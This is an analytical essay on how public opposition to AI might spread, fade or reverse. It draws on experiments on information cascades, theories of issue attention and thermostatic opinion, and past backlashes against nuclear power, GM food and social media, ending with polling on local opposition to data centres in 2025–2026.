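In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the first mechanism with two urns. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held one *a* and two *b*s. The researchers secretly chose an urn at random. Participants took turns to draw a ball from it in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. They earned money if they were right. A participant who relied only on their own ball would be right 67% of the time.

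Once the early guesses leaned far enough towards one urn, the best choice for later participants was to guess the same urn, whatever they had drawn themselves. This happened in 56 rounds of the main version, and a cascade formed in 41 of them. Some cascades settled on the wrong urn.

In *Information Cascades*, Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment but changed what participants were paid for. Participants who were paid when the group's majority verdict was correct relied more on their own draws, which gave the others more information. Substantial cascades formed when participants were paid for agreeing with the majority.

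Without such rewards, people may copy less than the theory predicts. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 experiments of this general kind in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010). On average, participants went against their own evidence only when it was more than twice as likely to be wrong as right, although they would have earned more by doing so whenever it was more likely to be wrong than right. In the model with 70% reliable evidence, the third person has only a 57% chance of being right if she copies against her own evidence. Many real people would probably stick to their own evidence at that point, which would give those who came later more information.

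A choice between songs, unlike a guess about an urn, has no right answer. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

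Popular songs became more popular, and unpopular ones less so, when people could see the download counts. The most popular songs also differed between worlds. Both effects grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of in a random grid. Songs that did best among people choosing independently rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

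Salganik and colleagues describe this as similar, but not identical, to an information cascade. Participants could download as many songs as they liked and listened to a song before deciding whether to download it. The download counts may mainly have influenced which songs people tried.

The follow-up study *Leading the Herd Astray* tested whether false popularity could become real. In a market with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs the false ranking became true over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity. If opinions about AI behave in the same way, social influence should matter most for questions on which the arguments are fairly balanced.

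Macy, Deri and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment for politics in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019). They asked 2,271 Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues that might become controversial, including one about robot lawyers. Participants were in ten separate groups. In two groups, people answered without knowing what anyone else had said. In the other eight, they could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree with each statement, and each answer updated this information for the next person.

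When people answered independently, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly on any statement. When they could see which party was more likely to agree, the average gap between the parties more than doubled, and the sides they took were often arbitrary. On 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one group of participants was more likely to disagree in another. In one group, Democrats favoured the statement on robot lawyers and Republicans opposed it.

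The first ten people to answer had a lasting influence. The party gap among them had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed, compared with 0.18 for the gap among people who answered independently. Squaring these correlations shows that the early answers could predict 45% of the variation in the later gap, and the independent answers 3%.

The design favoured this result. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which few people had an opinion, and asked each question "as a Democrat" or "as a Republican". Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a gap of one point looked the same as a gap of 50. The researchers withheld the exact figures because showing them could have let a few dissenters gradually undo a cascade. They also argue that people in real life usually know which party supports something but not by what margin.

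A second experiment, with 2,310 people, used the same statements but offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would agree more with the statements. Participants also had to consider why a party might hold the position before giving their own opinion. Cascades still formed, but the content of the statements mattered more. The independent answers now had a correlation of 0.69 with the outcome, compared with 0.42 for the answers of the first ten people. Even a short task that focused people on the issue seems to have weakened the influence of early answers.

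These results make it plausible that chance helped decide which party became more worried about AI. But supporters of the two parties switched positions after Donald Trump, the country's best-known politician, had taken a side. His influence on Republicans is a different process from ten strangers setting the direction of opinion on a new issue.

### What only looks like a cascade

Many people can change their minds at the same time without influencing one another. Kuran and Sunstein write that if an event makes millions of people separately notice a serious risk, their reaction is not a cascade. The jump in Pew's figures after ChatGPT came out could have come from a cascade, from separate reactions to the same news, or from both.

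Like-minded people also tend to group together. Suppose that half of adults oppose AI, and that people make friends with others of similar age, work and politics, so 80% of an opponent's friends are also opponents, compared with 20% of a non-opponent's friends. A researcher who found this pattern might conclude that opposition spreads between friends, even if nobody had influenced anyone. To show influence, the researcher would have to observe people changing their minds after their friends did, and rule out that they had all reacted to the same thing.

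Following one leader can also produce sudden agreement. If 1,000 people oppose AI because the same online creator does, their opinions are second-hand, but there is no cascade unless they also influence one another. If the creator changed their mind, followers who still relied on the creator might too. A cascade that had already spread widely might continue, because most people in it would be responding to friends and colleagues who might never have heard of the creator. Most real cases probably involve both, since followers repeat what they hear to other people.

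One way to separate a cascade from ordinary influence is to estimate *m*, the average number of further people whom each new opponent of AI persuades. If *m* is below one and stays constant, then

total number of new opponents = first group ÷ (1 − *m*).

If a news story turned 100 people against AI and each new opponent persuaded an average of *m* others, there would be about 125 new opponents in the end if *m* were 0.2, and 200 if it were 0.5. If *m* were one or more, the opinion would keep spreading until there were few people left to persuade. Experiments in which a message or a friend changes someone's opinion don't establish *m*, because they rarely track what that person then says to others.

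### What would show a cascade in opinion about AI

The clearest evidence of an information cascade would be people setting aside their own evidence about AI because of what others had concluded. For example, a nurse might find that an AI tool makes her work safer, but decide that it must be harmful because her colleagues all think so. Agreement alone would not be enough, because people in an ordinary herd also make the same choice, but strong enough private evidence would still change someone's mind, which it would not do in a cascade. To distinguish the two, Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, measured participants' beliefs as well as their choices. A survey could test for a cascade in opinions about AI by first recording people's own experience of it, then showing a random half what others think before asking everyone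 for their opinion of it.

To detect preference falsification, researchers would need to compare what people say in public with what they say in private. One way to estimate private opinion is a list experiment. Half of a random sample see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same four plus "AI does more good than harm". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the extra statement. If only 20% of a similar group say so in front of colleagues, many of those who agree are probably hiding their opinion.

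An availability cascade would be harder to establish. Researchers would have to show that media coverage and public alarm increased each other, and that both rose by more than new AI incidents could explain. They would also have to show that hearing a claim again made people more likely to believe or repeat it, even when the repetition added no evidence.

The main national polls on AI record what people think and sometimes how much they have heard, but not whose opinions they had encountered before forming their own. The results are therefore consistent with cascades but are not good evidence of them. In Pew's polls, concern did not rise between 2023 and 2025 even though people were hearing more about AI, which counts against a simple cascade in which hearing more steadily makes the whole country more worried. There could still have been smaller cascades among young adults or within one party,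 or a more recent one in people's judgments of AI, which have become more negative since 2025.

Macy and colleagues found that social influence divided the parties on a statement about robot lawyers, but few participants could have had a settled view of that subject. Researchers could repeat the experiment with both a familiar question, such as whether AI does more harm than good, and new proposals that hardly anyone has heard of. If most people's general opinion of AI is already settled, every world should give nearly the same answer to the familiar question, whatever the first ten people say, even if the worlds diverge on the new proposals. If they also diverged on the familiar question, early movers could probably still shift opinion of AI as a whole.

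## How cascades end or reverse, and what became of earlier opposition to technologies

Visible opposition to AI could fall for several reasons. People might dislike AI as much as before but stop thinking about it because something else worries them more. Enough of them might change their minds to reverse the balance of opinion. Or they might start saying what they already thought, which would change public statements but not private opinions.

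Researchers can use surveys to distinguish these changes. If attention fades, fewer people will name AI as one of the country's most important problems, but the share who think it does more harm than good will stay the same. If opinion flips, that share will fall too. If people are only becoming more candid, their anonymous answers will stay the same, while what they say in front of colleagues will move closer to those answers. A loss of attention is probably the easiest change to reverse, since one bad accident could bring attention back.

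### Why information cascades break easily

A large crowd in an information cascade can be relying on very little evidence. In the model with 70% reliable evidence, if the first two people make the same choice, the third copies them even when her own evidence points the other way. In that case she is only 57% confident that they are right. Later people whose evidence opposes the crowd are also 57% confident in its choice, because the choices after the first two add no evidence.

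If a newspaper then publishes one more piece of evidence against the popular option, as reliable as each person's own, it divides those odds by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33. The odds fall to 0.56 to 1, so people whose own evidence opposes the popular option start to reject it. People whose evidence supports it still choose it, at odds of 3.05 to 1. Because the two groups now choose differently, their choices again reveal their evidence. Three such reports together would start a cascade in the opposite direction, because even people with evidence for the popular option would reject it.

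The size of the crowd makes no difference as long as people realise how little evidence is behind it. Suppose a newcomer whose own evidence opposes the crowd mistook ten earlier choices for ten independent pieces of evidence. Even after counting her own evidence, she would put the odds that the crowd is right at about 2,050 to 1, and the newspaper report would lower them only to about 880 to 1. People who overrate the crowd like this will hold their opinions much more firmly than the model predicts.

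*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) calls the normal state of a cascade "precarious stability" and contrasts it with conformity that depends on punishing dissenters, which is much harder to disturb. If illustrators avoid image generators because they fear losing friends, a favourable study of the software will probably not change what they do.

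Even the possibility that the facts have changed can break a cascade. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, after 100 people have chosen, there is a 5% chance that the better option has become the worse one, so the next person should go back to her own evidence. The chance that the crowd eventually switches is over 9%, nearly twice the 5% chance that the options have changed places. AI systems change every few months, so a cascade about what they can do should be especially unstable, provided that people hear about the changes.

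A few independent people can also correct a mistaken crowd. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, added people to the model who ignore the crowd and act only on their own evidence. Nobody knows who they are, but they depart from the crowd more often when it is wrong than when it is right, so others can learn from the number of departures they see. The number of independent people needed grows more slowly than the crowd. If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula for the best rate implies roughly 110 such people among the first 1,000 and 170 among the first 10,000.

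### What happens after a cascade breaks

Laboratory cascades break even more often than the theory predicts. Earlier urn experiments used short sequences, which left little time for a cascade to collapse. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, used sequences of 20 or 40 people. Each participant drew a ball that pointed to the right urn either 56% or 67% of the time. In a working version of the paper, they reported that a cascade started in all 322 sequences, but only 25 lasted to the end.

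In 84% of cases, the participant who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so the choice gave useful information to those who came next. Wrong cascades that broke were followed by a right one just over a fifth of the time, while right cascades that broke were followed by a wrong one less than 6% of the time, so groups tended to improve. But most wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong side, so visible dissent from a consensus is weak evidence that the consensus is about to reverse.

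Cascades lasted much longer when people had better evidence. In an extra session where each ball indicated the right answer 75% of the time, 28 of 30 sequences produced a cascade that lasted through all 20 people. All of these participants earned money for being right and had no reason to care what the others thought of them, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a cascade ends when dissenters risk disapproval.

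### When a committed minority can change a convention

People who need to coordinate have a different reason to conform. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants each chose a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money if they chose the same name and lost money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name.

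The researchers then added people they had told to keep using a new name. In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25% of the group, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where it made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra member of the minority made the difference between failure and success.

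Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure. Earlier estimates of the critical share ranged from 10% to 40%, and in their own model the share rises when people remember more of their past interactions. The participants also had no attachment to the old name, and no rival group was equally determined to keep it. In the debate over AI, both opponents and enthusiasts may have committed minorities.

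A larger problem is that most opinions about AI aren't conventions. Participants in the game lost money whenever they disagreed with a partner, whereas neighbours who disagree about AI may lose nothing. The result is more relevant to customs, such as whether people in an office admit to using a chatbot. If many of them already use one in secret, fewer than 25% might be enough to change the custom, because they would only need to make the others feel safe admitting it.

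### Why public attention fades

Many issues lose political force without anyone changing sides. The economist Anthony Downs described how Americans typically lose interest in a problem (*Up and Down with Ecology*, 1972, quoted at length in the blog post *Issue-attention cycle*, 2018). At first only experts and interest groups worry about it, although conditions may be at their worst. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people become confident that the country can solve the problem quickly. They gradually realise that solving it would be expensive and that many people benefit from the way things are. Some become discouraged, some avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. Public attention then moves to another problem, though interest in the first may return from time to time.

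Downs thought that only some problems follow this cycle. The problems most likely to do so directly hurt a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, and come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few. They also stop being exciting once the dramatic events are over. AI could fit this description if it put people in particular occupations out of work while most people enjoyed cheaper services. If it threatened most people's jobs, they would have a daily reminder of the problem, and attention should last much longer.

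According to Downs, the agencies and programmes that governments create while people are paying attention "almost always persist". He relied on his own impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea with records of 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In most policy areas, this activity had a clear peak, which tended to come during or just after the peak of public concern.

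Peters and Hogwood found an average of 66% more activity after the peak than before it in the five areas where they could best compare the two periods. Some of the increase may reflect the general growth of the federal government, and a reorganisation doesn't prove that an agency achieved anything. But the finding supports Downs's claim that government doesn't simply return to its old state when the public loses interest. The Superfund law, which Congress passed after the alarm over Love Canal, still pays for cleaning up waste sites more than 40 years later.

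### When people get the policy they wanted

Demand for a policy can also fall because the government has supplied it. In Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien compares the public to a thermostat, which stops calling for heat once the room is warm enough. The model is

*R* = *P*\* − *P*,

where *P*\* is the amount of a policy that the public wants, *P* is the amount it has, and *R* is its demand for more.

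Suppose that, on a scale of strictness, Americans want AI regulation at 60 and have it at 40. Their demand for more is 20. If Congress passes a law that raises regulation to 55, demand for more drops to 5. If an accident then makes people want 70, that demand rises to 15. It is still lower than at the start, although people now want stricter regulation than they did before. A pollster who asked only whether the government should do more could easily conclude that support for regulation had weakened.

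Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about defence and five areas of social spending between 1977 and 1991. He measured demand for more spending by subtracting the share who thought the government spent too much from the share who thought it spent too little. When Congress approved more money, this demand fell, both for defence and across the social programmes.

This requires people to know roughly what the government is doing. In the Niskanen Center podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka explain that television and newspapers give a good signal of where national policy is heading. They find that the public as a whole, including less-informed people, responds to this signal. The model doesn't fit every subject. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue that it describes opinion on issues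 that divide the parties, while opinion on issues of "cultural shift" follows long trends as society's values change.

AI could be either kind of issue. If it is thermostatic, a strict federal law should reduce the share of people who want more regulation, and repealing many state laws should increase it. Neither would necessarily change how many people think AI does more harm than good. Some might feel better about AI because they believed the strict law had made it safer, but others would dislike it as much as before and feel less need for politicians to act.

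### Black Lives Matter after 2020

A surge in opinion can recede quickly, as support for the Black Lives Matter movement did. In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and millions of Americans joined protests. *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter* (Horowitz, Cox and Hurst, 2025) reports that 67% of adults supported the movement that June. By September support had fallen to 55%. A year later it was again 55%, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for Black Lives Matter declined after George Floyd protests*. Support was 51% in 2023 and 52% in 2025.

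Support had therefore lost 12 of the 15 points within about three months, and it then changed little for years. Attention also fell after the summer. People posted the movement's hashtag over 1.2 million times on a single day in June, and cable news discussed Black Americans far more in the month after Floyd's death than in September. But fading attention alone can't explain the polls. Pollsters asked all respondents directly whether they supported the movement, so some people must have changed their answers.

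Some of the June supporters may have felt pressure to agree with the protesters. This is less likely in an online survey such as Pew's, with no interviewer to impress, than in a conversation at work. Others may have supported the movement because of the video of Floyd's death and then heard more about riots, or about what their party's leaders thought. By 2025, 84% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans supported the movement.

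Young people's opinions also changed more lastingly than the national totals show. Keskintürk (2026), in *Generational Imprinting*, studied white Americans' opinions of the police between 2016 and 2024. After Floyd's death, young people's opinions became strongly unfavourable and stayed so, while older people's changed less and for a shorter time. Nearly all of the difference came from young Democrats and independents. Building on Zaller's theory of considerations, Keskintürk argues that young people have thought about fewer political questions, so a new argument that suits their politics has little to compete with.

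If this applies to AI, the recent rise in concern among Americans under 30 could persist, especially among young Democrats, even if concern falls in the rest of the population. The comparison is uncertain because Keskintürk studied the response to one extraordinary event, whereas young adults' concern about AI has risen over several years.

The institutional changes were less durable than Downs would have predicted. Companies expanded their diversity programmes after 2020, but many later cut them back, and Donald Trump ordered the federal government to end its own. A company can drop a voluntary programme much more easily than Congress can repeal a law. In September 2020, 52% of Americans expected the new attention to race to improve Black people's lives, but in 2025 only 27% of those who gave an opinion thought it had. This disappointment resembles the later stages of Downs's cycle.

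### Nuclear power

Nuclear power, genetically modified food and social media have all faced opposition that lasted long enough for pollsters to follow it, so these cases may make opposition to technology look more durable than it usually is. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought in vitro fertilisation was against God's will. In 1978, soon after the birth of the first baby conceived that way, Gallup found that 60% favoured it.

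In a 1975 Harris survey, 63% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 19% were opposed. Opposition jumped after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. Rosa and Dunlap (1994), in *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion*, traced how opposition then became the majority view. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 strengthened it. Almost none of these opponents had been harmed by a reactor or could check how safe one was. They relied on journalists, officials and scientists, but their opposition lasted for years.

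Later accidents had less predictable effects. Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour nuclear energy as one way of generating the country's electricity.

| Gallup, % of US adults | 2010 | 2012 | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour nuclear energy | 62 | 57 | 44 | 49 | 55 | 61 |
| Oppose it | 33 | 40 | 54 | 49 | 44 | 35 |

Gallup found 57% of Americans in favour of nuclear power just before the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, and 57% again a year later. Support fell to its lowest point in 2016, though there had been no new accident. Gallup suggested that cheap petrol had made people less worried about energy, and so less willing to accept nuclear power. If that is right, many people's opinions depended on what they thought the country would gain from nuclear power, as a considered view should.

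Support then recovered in both parties. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who favoured building more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. People had good reasons to reconsider, including climate change, high energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and growing demand for electricity. Some politicians also changed sides. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, had supported closing the state's last nuclear plant but signed a law in 2022 to keep it open. We can't tell from the polls how much of the recovery was due to these reasons and how much to people following their leaders.

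Several laws against nuclear power outlasted the public mood that led to them. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and the ban was still in force in 2025. After the Fukushima accident, Germany's parliament voted to phase out nuclear power, but when the last three reactors closed in April 2023, 59% of Germans polled for the broadcaster ARD thought the phase-out was the wrong decision. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025, by which time several of its reactors had already shut down.

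Public opposition was only one of the reasons reactor construction stopped. American utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before Three Mile Island because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Anyone who attributes the whole decline to public opinion will overestimate what opposition can achieve by itself.

### Genetically modified food

Opposition to genetically modified (GM) food has lasted for decades without a disaster like Chernobyl. Scientific reviews have found no evidence that the GM foods on the market are more dangerous to eat than other foods. But in Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who thought GM foods were worse for people's health rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Eating these foods doesn't give people much evidence about their safety, because most people can't tell which foods contain GM ingredients and wouldn't notice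 a small effect on their health.

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, suggested that much of the opposition to GM food doesn't depend on evidence about risk. In their survey, 64% of Americans opposed GM food, and 71% of these opponents agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great its benefits and how small its risks. These "absolutists" reported more disgust at the thought of someone eating GM food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers accounted for how people judged the risks and benefits.

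People may not mean such statements literally. Royzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* that most opponents object because they think GM food is risky and of little use. People who are convinced that a food is dangerous find it hard to imagine it without risks, so they might answer the hypothetical question with the real food in mind. A better test would be to convince opponents that a particular GM food was safe and useful, and then ask whether they still wanted to ban it.

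*Extreme Opponents of Genetically Modified Foods Know the Least but Think They Know the Most* (Fernbach et al., 2019) asked Americans how well they understood GM food, then gave them true-or-false questions about science and genetics. Stronger opponents tended to rate their understanding more highly but answer fewer questions correctly. The results were similar in France and Germany, and for opposition to gene therapy, but not for attitudes to climate change.

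These opponents appear to have strong opinions that are poorly informed. But a quiz on genetics covers only some of the reasons for opposing GM food. Someone might score badly on it and still have a reasonable objection to a few companies owning the rights to most seeds. The pattern is also a correlation, so teaching opponents genetics wouldn't necessarily change their minds, though there is some evidence that it can. McPhetres and colleagues (2019), in *Modifying Attitudes About Modified Foods*, found that students who learned the science behind GM food became more positive about it.

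Labels also seem to have reduced opposition to GM food. Vermont required them from July 2016, and many companies had warned that they would frighten customers. *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes Toward Genetically Engineered Food* (Kolodinsky and Lusk, 2018) compared Vermont with the rest of the country before and after the law. Opposition fell by 19% in Vermont relative to elsewhere. People may have felt more in control once they could avoid the food, or they may have trusted companies more for disclosing it. One small state is limited evidence, but the result suggests that winning a rule can reduce the anger of a campaign's supporters.

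The laws have lasted. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and afterwards required strict assessment and labelling. In 2015 more than half of its member states used a new right to keep GM crops out of all or part of their territory. By 2019, only 27% of Europeans in a Eurobarometer survey picked GM ingredients as one of the food risks that concerned them most, well behind pesticides and antibiotics. The main rules remained in force, although in December 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to relax them for some gene-edited plants. In the United States, Congress replaced Vermont's law with a weaker national requirement, which became mandatory in 2022.

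### Social media

Social media is the closest of the three to AI, because most people who disapprove of it also use it. In 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country. By 2019, only 50% did. In those years, Americans learned that Russian propaganda had spread on Facebook during the 2016 election and that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users. When Pew asked about social media itself in 2020, 64% said it had a mostly negative effect on the country and 10% said it had a mostly positive one.

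Few people left social media. Pew found that 68% of adults used Facebook in 2018 and 71% in 2025, while the share using Instagram rose from 35% to 50%. Disapproval has meanwhile spread among teenagers, the heaviest users. The share of American teenagers who thought social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age rose from 32% in 2022 to 48% in a survey published in 2025, though only 14% thought it had a mostly negative effect on them personally. In the ABC poll on AI, Americans were likewise much more negative about its effect on society than on themselves.

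People who keep using a product may still object to it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if other students stayed on it. But the students would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, give it up. A student may use TikTok mainly because being the only one without it would be worse. Someone who uses a chatbot to keep up with colleagues could likewise sincerely object to AI.

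Republicans and Democrats both became critical of social media, but for different reasons. In 2020, 78% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought its effect on the country was mostly negative. Republicans more often complained of censorship, and Democrats of misinformation and hate. Their different complaints made it hard for them to agree on a law, even when majorities of both disliked the same companies.

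Demand for regulation has been less stable than disapproval. The share of Americans who wanted more regulation of big technology companies fell from 56% in 2021 to 44% in 2022, then rose to 51% in 2024. Wlezien's thermostat model doesn't explain the fall, because Congress had passed no major new rules that could have satisfied people. Changes in attention or party politics may explain it instead.

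Other governments and some states did act. California passed a privacy law in 2018, a few months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. The European Union adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Since December 2025, Australia has barred children under 16 from having accounts on major platforms. Congress's most forceful measure was a 2024 law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and its supporters argued for it mainly on national security grounds. Most people still disapprove of social media, so none of these laws has yet been tested by a shift in public opinion.

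## How other grievances attach themselves to AI

Part of the opposition to AI may come from older grievances. Many Americans were already angry about living costs, billionaires, the party in power, the job market, electricity bills or the hours they spend looking at screens, and they may now direct some of that anger at AI. If these grievances account for much of the opposition, it could grow or shrink with them even if AI stayed the same.

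People attach a grievance to a new thing when they judge it by an issue they link it with. This differs from a causal complaint, which is a belief that the new thing itself makes something worse. Suppose a plumber and a teacher both oppose a data centre in their town after their electricity bills go up. The plumber has a causal complaint. He thinks customers will have to pay for the site's new power lines, and would drop his objection if the developer paid. The teacher has attached an older grievance to the data centre. She thinks the economy favours rich companies and sees the site as another example, so she doesn't care who pays for the lines. Her opinion may still be reasonable, since companies' past conduct is some guide to what they will do next.

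Some familiar grievances are complaints about AI itself. For example, an illustrator may object that a company trained an image generator on her drawings without paying her. Her grievance was caused by how the AI was developed, so relieving an unrelated one, such as high grocery prices, would not resolve it.

### The mood AI arrived in

Most Americans already thought the economy was unfair when AI became a political issue. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, by the progressive polling firm Blue Rose Research, reports an online survey of 6,265 people in December 2025.

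| % who agree | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life has become less affordable over the past year | 61 | 83 | 66 | 40 |
| Things in America are rigged for the elite | 64 | 88 | 67 | 41 |

Only 25% felt confident about their financial future. Harris voters and Trump voters pay similar prices, so the 43-point gap between them on affordability suggests that complaints about living costs are partly complaints about the party in power.

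People seem to extend this suspicion to AI. In March 2026, 56% of respondents distrusted leaders who said that AI would create economic gains for everyone, and 67% distrusted leaders who said it would not cause widespread job losses. More people were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI (56%) than for any reason (52%). The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since it includes job losses caused by AI. Mentioning AI may therefore have added to people's worry, though a four-point gap could be chance.

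Blue Rose Research concludes that voters see living costs and AI as "one unified threat". The published figures don't establish this, because they don't show whether the people who find life unaffordable are the same people who oppose AI.

### What Americans think of data centres

Americans were almost neutral about data centres as recently as November 2025. The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 people about several kinds of project in their area and scored the answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centres scored 0.51, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), compared with 0.37 for petrochemical plants, 0.57 for car factories and 0.61 for online retailers' warehouses.

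Opposition has since risen quickly. In 2025, polls for the climate news site Heatmap found 43% of voters in favour of a data centre near their homes and 42% against (Gizmodo, *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*). By August 2026, about three-quarters were against (NationofChange, *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home*, 2026). POLITICO's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026) found that opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

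Measured opposition to local data centres depends on the pollster. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a May poll by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, in which only 34% would oppose a data centre near their home and 38% would support one. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found in March that 71% opposed an AI data centre in their area and 53% opposed a nuclear plant there.

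Axios treats opposition to data centres as a stand-in for wider anger about AI, partly because only 8% of opponents in Milltown's poll knew of one near their home. That figure means little without the equivalent for supporters, which might be the same. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute provides better evidence in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), which used an experiment to compare data centres with landfills, warehouses and nuclear plants. The institute concluded that people weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities but treated a data centre as a chance to pass judgement on the AI industry.

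Opinions of data centres and of AI don't always move together. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% between early spring and summer 2026, while views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Among people who never used AI, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of non-users and 60% of heavy users opposed a local data centre. If this opposition only reflected views of AI, heavy users should have been much less opposed. Many people probably judge both the AI industry and the data centre itself, and give more weight to the industry when a question reminds them of it.

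The difference between two YouGov surveys fits this explanation. Ansolabehere's respondents were neutral about "a data center". A month later, *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) described a very large data centre for training AI, including its water and electricity use, and over 60% of respondents opposed having one nearby. Opinion can't have changed that much in a month without a dramatic event, so the description probably explains much of the difference.

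### Why people say they oppose them

Half of the opponents in Gallup's follow-up survey mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About one in five mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, such as higher bills. Complaints about AI itself came mostly from the remaining opponents. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, also found that resources were the largest group of objections, at 43%, while 35% concerned secrecy and the way officials approve projects.

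The reasons people give may not be the ones that matter most. In Ansolabehere's survey, people who expected a data centre to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. About half of that gap disappeared once he controlled for their expectations about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, but the term is so broad that it may partly measure whether people like the idea of a data centre at all.

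The claim that AI raises electricity bills is the easiest of these grievances to test. The University of Florida's Warrington College of Business notes that bills rose at about the time chatbots arrived. People could easily connect the two whether or not one caused the other. Researchers at the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared household bills across 24 states from 2014 to 2024 and found no clear rise in areas where a data centre had opened. Their study doesn't settle the question, because the data end before much of the current building boom, and comparing postcodes will miss most of the effect if a data centre raises prices across a whole regional grid.

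Politicians have also encouraged people to connect data centres with their bills and with the party in power. POLITICO counted 579 election ads that mentioned data centres in the main contested races of 2026. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them. Between January and October, the share of Americans who thought Republicans were keenest to build data centres rose from 38% to nearly half. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of Republicans opposed a local data centre, so hostility to the party in power can't fully explain the opposition.

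In the November 2026 elections, voters decided 47 local measures on data centres and related development, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) argues that this was an "affordability election", in which people who couldn't vote down grocery prices could vote down a data centre. The evidence for this is mixed. In a national poll that OpenAI paid for, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres, but only 23% chose them, and 15% chose harms from AI. More voters said their vote was affected by politicians who weren't listening (28%) than by the facilities themselves (23%).

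The same poll shows how easily a question can exaggerate an issue's importance. When the pollster asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, 57% said "a lot" or "some". When the pollster first asked the other half whether these positions had influenced them at all, only 33% said they had.

### Local campaigns and how protest spread

By October 2026, local governments in 445 of the 3,222 counties and similar areas in the United States had adopted 603 restrictions on data centres, 534 of them in 2026. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) found that 256 of the 445 counties had no recorded project. Some councils may have known of confidential plans, but many were probably preparing for a problem they had only heard about.

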